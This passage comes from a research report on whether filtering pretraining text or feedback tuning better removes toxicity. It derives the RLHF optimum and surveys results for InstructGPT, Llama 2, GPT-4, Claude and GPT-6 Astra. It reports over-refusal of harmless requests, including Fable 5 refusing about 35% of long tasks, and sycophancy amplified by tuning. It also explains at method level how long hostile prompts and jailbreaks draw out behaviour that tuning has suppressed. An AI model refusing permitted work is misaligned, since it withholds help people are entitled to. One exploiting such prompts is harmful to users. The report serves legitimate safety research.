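The claim about needing fewer safety examples matters most for the choice between filtering and tuning, but it has the least public evidence. Meta says it observed that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe, but it gives no figures. It cites three earlier papers, including those by Welbl and Xu and their colleagues, but neither of those two measured how many safety examples a model needs. The claim is plausible, because a model that already represents abuse well may need fewer examples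 to learn to avoid it. But one could also argue that a model trained on more heavily filtered data should need fewer, because it has less abusive behavior to unlearn.

Meta acknowledges that the base Llama 2 models did no better than other models on toxicity measures, and speculates that its light filtering might be the reason. It tells developers not to deploy the base models without significant safety tuning. Meta did exclude some sites known to hold a lot of personal information, so even Llama 2's corpus had some filtering for harm.

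### The case for curation

Critics saw many of the same failures and concluded that developers should choose their text more carefully. Bender, Gebru and colleagues objected in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) to corpora too large to document. Undocumented corpora are a particular problem for feedback tuning because raters can correct only the answers they see, and a developer who doesn't know what is in the corpus has to guess which questions will draw on its worst material.

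Knowing the sources can also help with patterns that no filter would find in a single document. Dodge and colleagues tested a question-answering model whose base had trained on C4, asking it to choose between members of different ethnic groups in questions such as who was a bad driver. The model tended to link "Jewish" with good things and "Arab" with bad ones. In C4 itself, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". That gap of 7.5 points was only 4.5 points in C4's New York Times articles, and there was no gap in its Al Jazeera articles. The choice of sources might therefore change what a model associates with a group. Dodge and colleagues say they did not show that the text caused the model's bias, and they doubt that selecting websites would be enough to balance many biases at once.

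Baack is more concerned with who takes responsibility. Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech in, partly because some researchers want to study it. Its director told Baack that a language model's behaviour should be changed at the point of use, not where the text comes in. Developers often reuse a ready-made filtered version of the crawl. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), which summarises Baack's research, the popular versions rely on simplistic filters that often target pornography or boilerplate and leave in much other harmful text. Developers are left to handle the rest with RLHF, and Baack thinks it is unclear whether tuning can contain it as models grow.

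Baack proposes organisations that only filter training data. The people who made the popular filtered crawls were mainly trying to train a model and didn't update their filters in response to criticism after publication. A dedicated group could keep improving its filters and publish how they work. This would address several objections to filtering, since most of the evidence against it concerns a word list made for another purpose and classifiers with known biases.

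Critics also object to the harm done to people who have to read abusive text. Baack notes that keeping a general-purpose model safe through tuning depends on data workers, often in precarious conditions. The best-known account is Billy Perrigo's 2023 report in Time on Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI. But their labels went into a classifier to detect such text, and a developer needs much the same labels to build a harm filter for pretraining data. Testing a filter also exposes people to harmful text. Welbl and colleagues had 49 annotators rate their models' outputs, let them opt out, and surveyed their well-being. The harm to workers doesn't clearly favour either method, but it is a reason to pay and protect them properly whichever one a developer uses.

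### What developers filter now

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their training data, and they conclude that interest in robust pretraining filters fell sharply as developers turned to measures after pretraining. They list ten models whose reports don't mention harm filtering of the pretraining data, among them Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. Still, it would be too simple to say that developers gave up on curation and switched to RLHF.

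Silence is weak evidence that a developer did no filtering, however, because a developer may filter without saying so. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are tuned versions of other developers' models and had no pretraining corpus of their own to filter. The same survey lists harm filters of some kind for Qwen, Gemma, Yi, Falcon and Gemini. Google reports that it removed harmful content for Gemini in line with its policies, and that it used both hand-written rules and classifiers for Gemma. Google therefore relied on both filtering and tuning.

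There is clearer evidence that developers now disclose less about their training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports tend to describe filtering in a sentence or two and rarely include the code. Baack adds that leading companies increasingly withhold information about their pretraining data for competitive reasons. An outsider who reads that a company removed "harmful" content can't tell whether it dropped a few pornographic sites or a tenth of the web.

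The survey also credits Bender, Gebru and colleagues with inspiring a generation of models with specific harm filters. It gives C4 as an example, but C4's blocklist is older than their critique. Harm filtering began before RLHF became the standard way to make a chatbot, and it continued afterwards.

Beam is a more recent example of using both filtering and later tuning. Reflection AI deduplicated the corpus, partly to limit memorisation, filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and scrubbed sensitive personal details from all the pretraining data. After pretraining, it trained a separate copy of the model for safety, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning that aimed to reduce both harmful help and needless refusals. Safety-related examples made up 1.6% of the supervised data for this copy, which then served as one of two teachers for the final model.

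Reflection AI discarded text mostly for reasons of quality. Deduplication, hand-written rules and a quality classifier cut its general English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 6.7 trillion. The team checked the classifier on a small set of difficult pages that included well-written documents on taboo subjects, so it evidently judged the quality of writing separately from whether the subject was acceptable. The company says it will add filters for individual harms in future. Beam therefore seems to depend mainly on its tuning to deal with hateful or dangerous text that is neither sexual nor private.

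## What the mathematics of feedback tuning says it can remove

The objective that feedback tuning maximises partly determines how rare it can make an unwanted behaviour. A short derivation covering both RLHF and DPO suggests that tuning can make an unwanted answer extremely unlikely but not impossible.

### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y before feedback tuning, q(y) the probability afterwards, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training looks for the q that maximises

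Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

Here Σ q(y) r(y) is the average reward. The sum that β multiplies is the KL divergence, which is zero if tuning changes nothing and grows as q moves away from p. The number β sets how strongly the formula penalizes moving away. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT, and Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default for DPO.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the best possible q as follows.

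1. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising Σ q(y) [ log( q(y) / p(y) ) − r(y)/β ].
2. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm. This gives Σ q(y) log( q(y) / [ p(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).
3. The products p(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to one. Call their total Z, and define q\*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which does add up to one. The quantity to minimise is now Σ q(y) log( q(y) / q\*(y) ) − log Z.
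4. Z doesn't depend on q. The remaining sum is the KL divergence between q and q\*, which is never negative and is zero only if the two are identical. So the optimum is q\*.

The tuned probability of an answer is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. The formula is the same whatever the source of the reward, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it for both human preferences and automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

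The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so any answer with a non-zero probability before tuning still has one after it. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so this applies to every possible answer, including the worst ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this effect of the penalty as an advantage, because it stops a model from collapsing onto a single answer.

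Reducing the probability of an output to exactly zero requires a different target. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. The target can assign zero probability to every text containing one and keep the other texts in their old proportions. A simple way to do this is to discard each unacceptable output and sample again, which changes what users see without changing the model. This method is only as reliable as the check that decides which outputs are unacceptable.

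### A worked example

Comparing two answers, a and b, makes Z cancel out:

q\*(a) / q\*(b) = p(a) / p(b) × exp( [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β )

So tuning multiplies the odds of a toxic answer by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward. Suppose that 1% of the model's answers to a prompt are toxic, and all score 4β below the clean ones. Tuning multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, so the toxic rate falls to about 0.02%. The table also shows what happens if a hostile prompt raises the starting rate to 60%, if the reward model scores toxic and clean answers the same, and if raters slightly prefer the toxic ones.

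| Case | Toxic rate before | Reward of toxic answers compared with clean ones | Toxic rate after | Chance of at least one toxic answer in 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary prompt | 1% | 4β lower | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Hostile prompt | 60% | 4β lower | 2.7% | 49% |
| Reward model sees no difference | 1% | the same | 1% | 22% |
| Raters slightly prefer the toxic answer | 1% | 1β higher | 2.7% | 49% |

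These numbers are only illustrative, because real answers don't fall into two groups with one score each. On the hostile prompt, tuning cuts the toxic rate from 60% to 2.7%, but at that rate about half of all batches of 25 samples still contain at least one toxic answer.

A gap of 4β also reflects only a modest preference among raters. Reward gaps are log odds of raters' choices, so at β = 0.1 raters choose the clean answer about 60% of the time. With a gap of 1β in the other direction, they choose the toxic answer 52.5% of the time, and at the optimum that faint preference makes toxic answers more than two and a half times as common.

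### Three predictions

First, the effect of tuning should depend on what raters notice and prefer. Tuning should work best on harms they can recognise in a single answer, such as slurs and open threats. Raters can't easily recognise a confident falsehood that they believe themselves, or a stereotype that shows up only across thousands of answers, such as making the doctor in a story a man slightly too often. Each of those stories looks fine, so the reward model should not score it lower, and the share of male doctors should stay roughly where it was.

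For the same reason, an unwanted behaviour that raters like should become more common. The best-studied case is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it from biased comparisons to a biased reward model and then to the tuned model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises that analysis as showing that tuning makes sycophancy more or less common depending on how agreement correlates with reward among the starting model's answers. It adds that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction. If so, checking whether raters agree won't reveal the bias.

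Second, removal should depend on which prompts the tuning covered. The derivation treats each prompt separately and holds only for prompts in the training set. For any other prompt, the result depends on how the network generalises. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although such prompts made up a tiny part of its tuning data. However, it often replied in English to prompts in other languages. A model that avoids abuse in ordinary English chat may not do so in a rarely covered language or an unusual format, and the effect of tuning is probably weaker there.

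Third, toxicity should still depend on the prompt after tuning. The hostile prompt in the example raises the odds of a toxic answer about 150 times before tuning. If the reward gap is the same for hostile and harmless prompts, it raises the odds after tuning by the same factor. Tuning may reduce this difference if developers include hostile prompts and raters object more strongly to bad answers there. A test that uses only harmless prompts will still miss much of the remaining risk.

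### A theorem about hostile prompts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, roughly as if it sometimes wrote like the polite sources in its training data and sometimes like the abusive ones. They prove that if the bad component is consistently bad and its text is statistically distinguishable from the rest, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as that component, however small the component's share of the mixture.

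In the proof, a prompt is evidence about which component is writing, and enough evidence can outweigh any starting share above zero. A smaller share requires a longer prompt, but the length grows only with the logarithm of one over the share, so cutting the share from 1% to 0.01% at most doubles the length the proof requires. Feedback tuning shrinks the share without making it zero, so a tuned model is still vulnerable to a long enough prompt.

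It is unclear how well real models fit these assumptions. Wolf and colleagues say there is no natural way to extract the two components from a model, so their experiments on Llama 2 used separately tuned models as stand-ins. The theorem also covers only a fixed model with no separate filter on its inputs or outputs, and they note that a limit on prompt length might in theory rule out the necessary prompt. Based on their measurements, they conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, which would shorten the prompt needed to bring it out.

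*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a different statistical model. It also proposes a modified RLHF objective, and models trained with it resisted attacks better than models trained with standard RLHF on two sets of tests. A proof that some risk must remain therefore doesn't mean that developers have already reduced the risk as far as possible.

The formula suggests that the effects of filtering the corpus and feedback tuning should multiply. If filtering halves the starting odds of a toxic answer and the reward gap stays the same, the tuned odds halve as well. These results don't show that filtering would be better than tuning, since a network trained on perfectly clean text would still give every string of tokens some probability.

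### How far real training departs from the formula

**Training doesn't reach the optimum.** *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, only approximately maximises the objective. The algorithm also learns from answers the model produces, and InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 of them. At a toxic rate of 1%, about 2,560 would be toxic, but at 0.02% only about 50 would be. As the rate falls, training has fewer toxic answers to learn from, so the rate may stop falling while it is still well above the theoretical one.

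Developers can also decide in advance how far the model may move. In an experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) adjusted β during training to target a KL divergence of 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

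Such a limit matters much more for some prompts than for others. Nearly eliminating a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers takes a divergence of only 0.01, but if a prompt has raised the rate to 60%, it takes 0.92. With a limit of 0.1 on that prompt alone, training could only reduce the rate to about 38%. In practice the limit would normally apply to an average over prompts, which allows a larger divergence on a few hostile prompts.

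In both InstructGPT and standard DPO, p is the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model. The formula therefore doesn't measure how much the supervised stage removed. That stage could have cut a toxic rate of 10% to 1% before raters compared any answers. It wouldn't reduce any output's probability to exactly zero either, because the supervised model also gives every token some probability.

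**Some developers may leave out the KL penalty.** *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that most practical methods include one. Korbak and colleagues show that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, so a toxic answer with a lower score has a probability of exactly zero. A very weak penalty can have nearly the same effect, since the optimal policy itself may then concentrate on few answers, according to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

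This is not a very attractive way to remove toxicity, because it sacrifices variety and relies entirely on the reward model being right. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings of the answers were best with β at around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which the reward model's score kept rising after the true quality of the answers had stalled or fallen.

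*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) explains that a KL penalty may not prevent this if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. It also studies a penalty based on Rényi divergence, whose optimum can remove low-scoring answers entirely. So the KL penalty guarantees that something always remains, but not every form of feedback tuning does.

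**The most serious objection seems to be that a non-zero probability may be too small to matter.** If raters choose the clean answer 90% of the time and β is 0.1, the formula reduces a toxic rate of 1% to about three in a trillion. A service that gave a billion answers a day would then produce a toxic one about once a year. At the worked example's rate of 0.02%, it would produce about 185,000 a day. Knowing only that the probability is above zero doesn't tell us which case applies, so we have to measure it.

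Some evidence suggests that what remains after tuning in real models is large enough to matter. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely individual prompts were to draw harmful information from two tuned Claude models and their base models. Many prompts had a small but non-zero chance of producing the unwanted behaviour. Even prompts that the model mostly refused sometimes yielded useful instructions when the researchers sampled repeatedly.

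Jones and colleagues also found that much of the risk often comes from the few prompts most likely to produce the unwanted behavior, and that the highest likelihoods grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. An average over a few hundred prompts could easily hide such a risk.

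The way a model chooses its words can also hide toxic answers it could still give. A model that always outputs the most likely next token gives one answer per prompt, and a toxic answer with a probability of 2.7% may never appear. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that training can identify the best answer long before it gets the other probabilities right. Ouyang and colleagues always used the most likely token in their automatic tests, so those tests provide little information about rarer answers. This method also no longer avoids a toxic answer once a hostile prompt has made that answer the most likely one.

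### Why mixing in pretraining text can bring behaviour back

The formula also leaves out the pretraining text that Ouyang and colleagues mixed into reinforcement learning to preserve the model's general language skills. Raising β to 100 times its usual value had not been enough to preserve them. Mixing in this text adds γ times the average log probability of passages drawn at random from GPT-3's training data to the objective, with γ set to 27.8.

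This term treats good and bad text alike. If a passage contains abuse, the model scores better by giving that abuse a higher probability, whereas the reward model pushes the probability down. In the worked example, tuning made a toxic answer 54 times less likely, which lowered its log probability by about 4. Each time a similar passage appeared in the mixed-in text, the objective would include that loss, multiplied by γ. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the more tuning suppresses the behaviour, the more strongly this term pushes to restore it.

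The effect should appear mostly on prompts that resemble web pages, because the extra term covers that kind of text. Ouyang and colleagues' results are weakly consistent with this. When the model continued sentences from the web without further instruction, average toxicity was slightly higher with the pretraining mix than without it at all three model sizes. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, there was no consistent difference. The researchers used eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer, about two million in total, so filtering the mix for toxicity would have been a far smaller job than filtering GPT-3's whole corpus.

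## What developers measured before and after tuning

Developers can compare a large pretrained model with its tuned version, which outsiders often can't do. The reported effects of tuning have grown a lot since 2022. InstructGPT was only slightly less toxic than GPT-3, but a year later Meta reported almost no toxic output from its tuned Llama 2 models. Much of the difference probably comes from what each developer told its raters to reward.

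### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They chose a more toxic selection than the standard test uses, so the differences between models are more informative than the absolute scores.

The result depended on the instruction given with the opening. When instructed to be safe and respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. With no instruction, it had no advantage. When instructed to write something toxic, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. Human raters judged outputs for 1,729 of the openings and confirmed the first two results.

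This makes sense because labellers put helpfulness first during training. When a prompt asks for abuse, they may prefer the abusive answer, and tuning should then make such answers more common. Ouyang and colleagues write that following harmful instructions is perhaps their models' greatest limitation.

The same test also allows a rare comparison between RLHF and the supervised fine-tuning that precedes it. The model with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF was the least toxic of all. However, raters liked its continuations least and thought they fitted the openings worst, so it may have been writing very short or broken text, which is seldom abusive. The test therefore doesn't show that RLHF made the model more toxic, but it also provides no evidence that RLHF removed any toxicity left after supervised fine-tuning.

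The team learned even less about harm from ordinary use. Labellers checked answers to real customers' prompts for sexual content, violence and denigration of protected groups, but found too few cases to show a significant difference between models. The team had earlier asked labellers to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text.

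InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, which use pairs of sentences that differ in, for example, a person's gender. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly the model divided its probability between the two sentences. An even split scores one bit of entropy, the maximum, and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. InstructGPT's scores were similar to GPT-3's, and lower when it was told to be respectful. But this measure penalises any strong preference, including one for the less stereotyped sentence, and the team thought the instructed model had mainly become more certain. The result is therefore evidence that tuning failed to even out the model's preferences, but weaker evidence that it made the model more prejudiced.

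Tuning helped more with falsehoods. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, GPT-3's answers included made-up information 41% of the time, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. A labeller can catch these errors by checking the answer against the prompt.

### Training for harmlessness

Anthropic trained for harmlessness directly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers talk to a model that offered two answers at each turn. In some conversations the workers wanted help and picked the more helpful answer. In others they tried to provoke harmful answers, which is called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful one. The reward model learned to favour the answers picked as more helpful and penalise those picked as more harmful. Unlike InstructGPT,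 the assistant could therefore earn a higher reward by refusing a request.

Early versions were too quick to refuse mildly sensitive questions or advise users to seek professional help. The team attributed this partly to the red-teaming data, in which workers had marked the worse answer at each turn. The data had plenty of information about what to avoid but very little about how to respond well to a hostile or troubled person.

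Bai and colleagues also found that RLHF made the model's language more positive about all the groups they tested but did not remove the differences between groups. This is roughly what one would expect if raters judge each answer on its own.

Later in 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published a larger comparison in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Crowd workers made 38,961 attacks on four kinds of model, in sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters:

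- a plain language model, shown one example conversation so that it would act as a chatbot;
- the same model with a long prompt full of examples of good behaviour;
- the prompted model with rejection sampling, where the system generated 16 answers and showed the worker only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF.

The prompted model was no harder to attack than the plain one. Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as model size increased. Models using rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, though often because they gave evasive answers.

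This study is better evidence about RLHF than most later comparisons because the same people attacked models of the same sizes from one developer. It also shows how much harmful behaviour a developer can suppress just by selecting among a model's outputs. But reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. The reward model had also learned from similar earlier attacks, so the test may overstate how well the models would resist unfamiliar ones.

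### Llama 2

Meta tuned its Llama 2 chat models for safety using supervised examples, RLHF with a separate reward model for safety, and training on answers the model had given when instructed to be safe. *Llama 2* compares the base and tuned models on prompts from ToxiGen, using a classifier to label outputs as toxic or not. It also tests them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

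| Parameters | Toxic outputs, base | Toxic outputs, tuned | Truthful and informative answers, base | Truthful and informative answers, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 21.25% | 0.00% | 33.29% | 57.04% |
| 13 billion | 26.10% | 0.00% | 41.86% | 62.18% |
| 34 billion | 21.19% | 0.02% | 43.45% | 67.20% |
| 70 billion | 24.60% | 0.01% | 50.18% | 64.14% |

On these prompts, tuning nearly eliminated toxic output. Meta had deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data, so the table is probably the best single piece of evidence that later tuning can make up for that choice in ordinary conversation. Tuning was much less effective against falsehoods. More than a third of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers on TruthfulQA were still untruthful, uninformative or both. The contrast fits the prediction that tuning works best on faults that raters can easily see.

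The drop in toxicity may overstate what changed. A ToxiGen prompt is a list of statements about a group. A base model continues the list with similar statements, while a chat model replies to it as a message from a user. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to converse. Meta also generated the outputs with little randomness, which makes rarer answers less likely to appear. The figures don't measure how the model responds to people who try to defeat the tuning.

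Meta had people judge its tuned chat models' answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. The models did well against other companies' models, but Meta warns that its content standards probably favoured its own models. The test didn't compare the models before and after tuning.

Another of Meta's experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of safety data. Meta trained six versions of a model on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, varying the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose, the worst answers disappeared, and the helpfulness score stayed about level. The scores came from Meta's own reward models, and a model trained to get high scores from a reward model should be expected to do well on it. All six versions started from the same pretraining, so the experiment can't test Meta's claim that lightly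 filtered models need fewer safety examples.

### The price in false refusals

More safety data also made the Llama 2 model refuse more harmless requests. On Meta's ordinary helpfulness prompts, false refusals rose from one to eight, or about 0.05% of the prompts. On 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look dangerous, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. The wrongly refused prompts contained words such as "bomb" and "kill", or the phrase "Christmas crack", a kind of sweet.

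Both measurements are useful, but either one would be misleading if quoted alone. Most users would rarely get a false refusal, but someone whose work or life involves sensitive subjects, such as a nurse with a question about overdoses, might get them often. An average over all users gives very little weight to that person's problem, much as an average toxicity score gives little weight to rare abuse.

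False refusals can also inflate safety scores, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on a set of harmful requests. Later developers have therefore usually tested models on both harmful and harmless requests.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It also reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

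These figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which had already been through feedback tuning, so neither figure is a before-and-after measurement of RLHF. GPT-4 also had a more capable base model and different pretraining data, from which OpenAI had removed some sexual text. OpenAI also changed the safety training by supplementing human preferences with classifiers built from GPT-4 itself, which followed a written rubric and rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Any of these changes could account for part of the drop.

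OpenAI measured GPT-4's truthfulness before and after tuning with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model resists common misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of GPT-4's advantage appeared after tuning. The report has no matching toxicity figure for base GPT-4. OpenAI describes its safety measures overall as limited and, in some cases, brittle.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

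Developers now publish most of their safety figures in system cards, long reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) is unusually useful because Anthropic tested the model with and without the system prompt, the written instructions that the claude.ai chat service places before each conversation. For these tests, Anthropic switched off the model's usual additional safeguards, such as real-time monitoring.

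The tests use clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. In the table, a harmful response is one that helps with the harm the user asked for.

| Model | Harmful responses, no system prompt | Harmful responses, claude.ai prompt | False refusals, no system prompt | False refusals, claude.ai prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
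| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Fable 5.1 gave about one eleventh as many harmful responses with the system prompt as without it, using the same weights. InstructGPT depended even more on instructions, as it was less toxic than GPT-3 only when told to be respectful. Fable 5.1 refuses most harmful requests without being told to, so training has changed its default behavior a lot. But the system prompt still makes a large difference, and a company that builds on the model directly may leave it out.

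Fable 5.1 was the newest of these models and did worst without the prompt. Anthropic attributes most of its gap with Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to give an injection dose, then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Many public health workers would defend that answer, and Anthropic says it graded strictly to see more kinds of possible failure. The 5.33% therefore includes some responses whose harmfulness is debatable.

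Fable 5.1 was less reliable in longer conversations than on single requests. Without the system prompt, it responded safely to 99.3% of single requests that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of simulated conversations on the same subject, with a margin of error of 14 points. With the prompt, the conversation figure rose to 94%. In child safety conversations, the prompt raised it from 84% to 100%.

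Some of that gap arises because one bad turn fails the whole conversation. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing at each of ten turns would get through about 60% of conversations cleanly. But Anthropic's reviewers also saw the model weaken as conversations went on. Sometimes it relaxed a limit it had already set, or helped before it had worked out what the user intended. It was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

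System prompts are also quicker to change than weights. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this mostly by editing the claude.ai system prompt, and left the training fix for later models. Claude.ai users might not have noticed the problem, even though the tuned model still had it.

These figures measure the harmful behaviour that remained after tuning. Anthropic did not put the same requests to the base model, so the figures don't show how much tuning removed. They mostly cover harmful assistance, such as help with drugs or surveillance, and only partly cover the abuse that models produce without being asked, which RealToxicityPrompts was built to find.

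### OpenAI's changing tests

OpenAI has made its tests harder as its models improved. In August 2025, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* reported that two open-weight models were mostly within one or two points of OpenAI's o4-mini model on the company's standard test of disallowed content. The differences were larger on a second test, the Production Benchmarks, which used longer and less straightforward conversations that more closely resembled real use. Both open models tended to do significantly better than o4-mini on this test, though the smaller one did worse on illicit and violent requests.

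According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the standard tests had become too easy to be informative by September 2026. OpenAI now reports results on harder benchmarks built around conversations that its existing models handled badly. GPT-6 Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category. It also refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer needless warnings.

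OpenAI cautions that error rates on these conversations don't represent average use, and that readers shouldn't generally compare scores across system cards. A change in score from one card to the next therefore doesn't show whether models got better or worse.

A test built from old models' failures also tends to favour new models. Suppose two models each mishandle 5% of conversations, but largely different ones. If the developer builds the test only from conversations the first model mishandled, the second will look far better, although both are equally safe overall. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem in its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Its attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, so OpenAI expected those models to score lower.

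Still, this probably can't explain all of Astra's improvement. Half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and Astra also improved against attackers that adapted over several turns. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques for making the model more robust. About one attack in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, before any outside safeguard could block it.

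OpenAI's comparison doesn't separate feedback tuning from other changes either. The company credits Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, but doesn't report how much each contributed. If less harmful pretraining text contributed, some of the gain came from curation, which RLHF was supposed to make less necessary. Similarly, Anthropic says it filtered and classified Fable 5.1's training data but doesn't specify what it removed.

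### Refusals from outside the model

Users may meet many false refusals even when a system card reports a low rate. Anthropic put Fable 5's rate at 0.01% without a system prompt, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed the work to an older model partway through.

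The two sets of results are compatible. Anthropic ran its test without the released product's safeguards, while the outside testers used the product itself. They also asked different questions, many in fields where Anthropic had deliberately chosen wide safety margins. Some refusals were correct by Anthropic's own standards, but the company evidently thought too many were mistakes. By August it had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

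The costs and benefits of tuning are harder to weigh when some tests cover the model alone and others cover the whole product. A developer can train a model to refuse very little and have a separate classifier block dangerous subjects. Tests of the model alone will then show almost no false refusals, while tests of the product may show many. The product may also be much safer than the tuned model inside it. A fair comparison would measure both costs and benefits on the model alone, or both on the product.

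### How much of the feedback is still human

People supplied all of InstructGPT's preference labels. Anthropic began to replace some human labels in December 2022 with *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a language model judge which of two answers better followed a short list of written principles. They used these judgements to train an assistant to be harmless, and still used human labels to train it to be helpful. The assistant was less evasive than its predecessor and usually explained its objection when it declined a harmful request. OpenAI used rubric-based classifiers for GPT-4 a few months later.

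Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the training judgements for the leading products of 2026 came from people. Anthropic says that it trained Fable 5.1 to match the values in Claude's constitution, which it wrote for that purpose, and that it pays crowd workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. It doesn't say how many of the training judgements came from those workers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference in the training summary for the next model, released in November. OpenAI's account of Astra's training is no more specific about who or what judged the answers.

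Language models have also taken over other parts of the process. OpenAI trains Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for successful attack prompts. In Anthropic's conversation tests, an older Claude model plays the user, following a specification written by the company's experts. Automation allows far more attacks and conversations than 40 contractors could produce, which may be one reason robustness has improved. But a blind spot shared by related models could then affect both training and testing.

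The label "RLHF" therefore covers rather different methods in 2022 and 2026. InstructGPT's weak results are poor evidence about the limits of current training, and Astra's strong results are also poor evidence about what human ratings alone can do. To separate the effects of human and AI judgements, a developer would have to tune separate copies of one base model with each, then test all the copies and the base model on the same harmful and harmless requests.

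## Independent tests of toxicity, stereotypes and memorised text

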